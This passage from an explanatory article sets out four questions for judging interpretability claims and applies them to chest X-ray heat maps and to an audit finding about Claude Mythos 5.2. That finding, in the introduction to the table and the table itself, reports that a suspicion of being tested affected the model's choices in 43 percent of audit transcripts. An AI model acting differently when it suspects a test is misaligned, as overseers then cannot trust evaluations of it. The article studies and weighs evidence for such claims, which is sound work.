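They conclude that researchers should put clear definitions and evaluation ahead of new methods. They consider the objection that in deep learning the methods came first and the theory is still catching up. They answer that new deep learning methods visibly improved predictions, so researchers could tell they were making progress, whereas explanation research has no comparably clear signal. This answer is persuasive, and it also explains why users keep old methods, since a hospital notices when a classifier becomes less accurate but sees no obvious sign when its explanations are wrong.

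The harm to users is probably smaller than you would expect from the number of misleading maps, but nobody has measured it well enough to call it small. Researchers' silence is only part of the cause, since medical heat maps stayed in use despite loud criticism that reached the radiology press.

### Four questions to ask of any interpretability claim

Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a checklist for research papers: a precise goal, a claim that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness, a concrete use and a trial with the intended users. Someone deciding whether to buy a product or approve a model can start with fewer questions, as long as one of them is whether the method's inventors still use it. The table applies four questions to the claims that a heat map shows why software flagged a chest X-ray, and that a suspicion of being tested affected Claude Mythos 5.2's choices in 43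 percent of audit transcripts.

| Question | The heat map | The 43 percent |
|---|---|---|
| What does it assume? | The brightest areas are those the classifier relied on | The readouts correctly report what the model was representing |
| What would show it to be false? | The map stays the same when the classifier starts making mistakes, as Zhang and colleagues found | Scores stay high after researchers suppress the model's recognition of tests |
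| Which baseline did it beat? | In the tests by Arun and colleagues, only XRAI beat an average outline that ignores the patient | The comparison cheema reports is with earlier Claude models, which shows a trend but not an error rate |
| Do its authors still use it? | Andrea Vedaldi, who co-wrote the 2013 paper on gradient maps, later turned to blurring parts of the image | Yes, as of November 2026 |

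A vendor should be able to answer the first two questions in a sentence each. If no result would count against the claim, a buyer has no reason to treat the explanation as evidence. The baseline should be something easy to compute that ignores the model or the case at hand, like the average outline, because beating another disputed method proves little.

The last question is usually the hardest for outsiders to answer, because researchers seldom update old papers. Outsiders can check what the same researchers used the next time they faced the same problem, or write and ask them. If the inventors have stopped using the method, it's worth asking why, because they may just have changed subject. A developer who has built a product on the method should know the reason, or be willing to compare the method with a baseline to find out.
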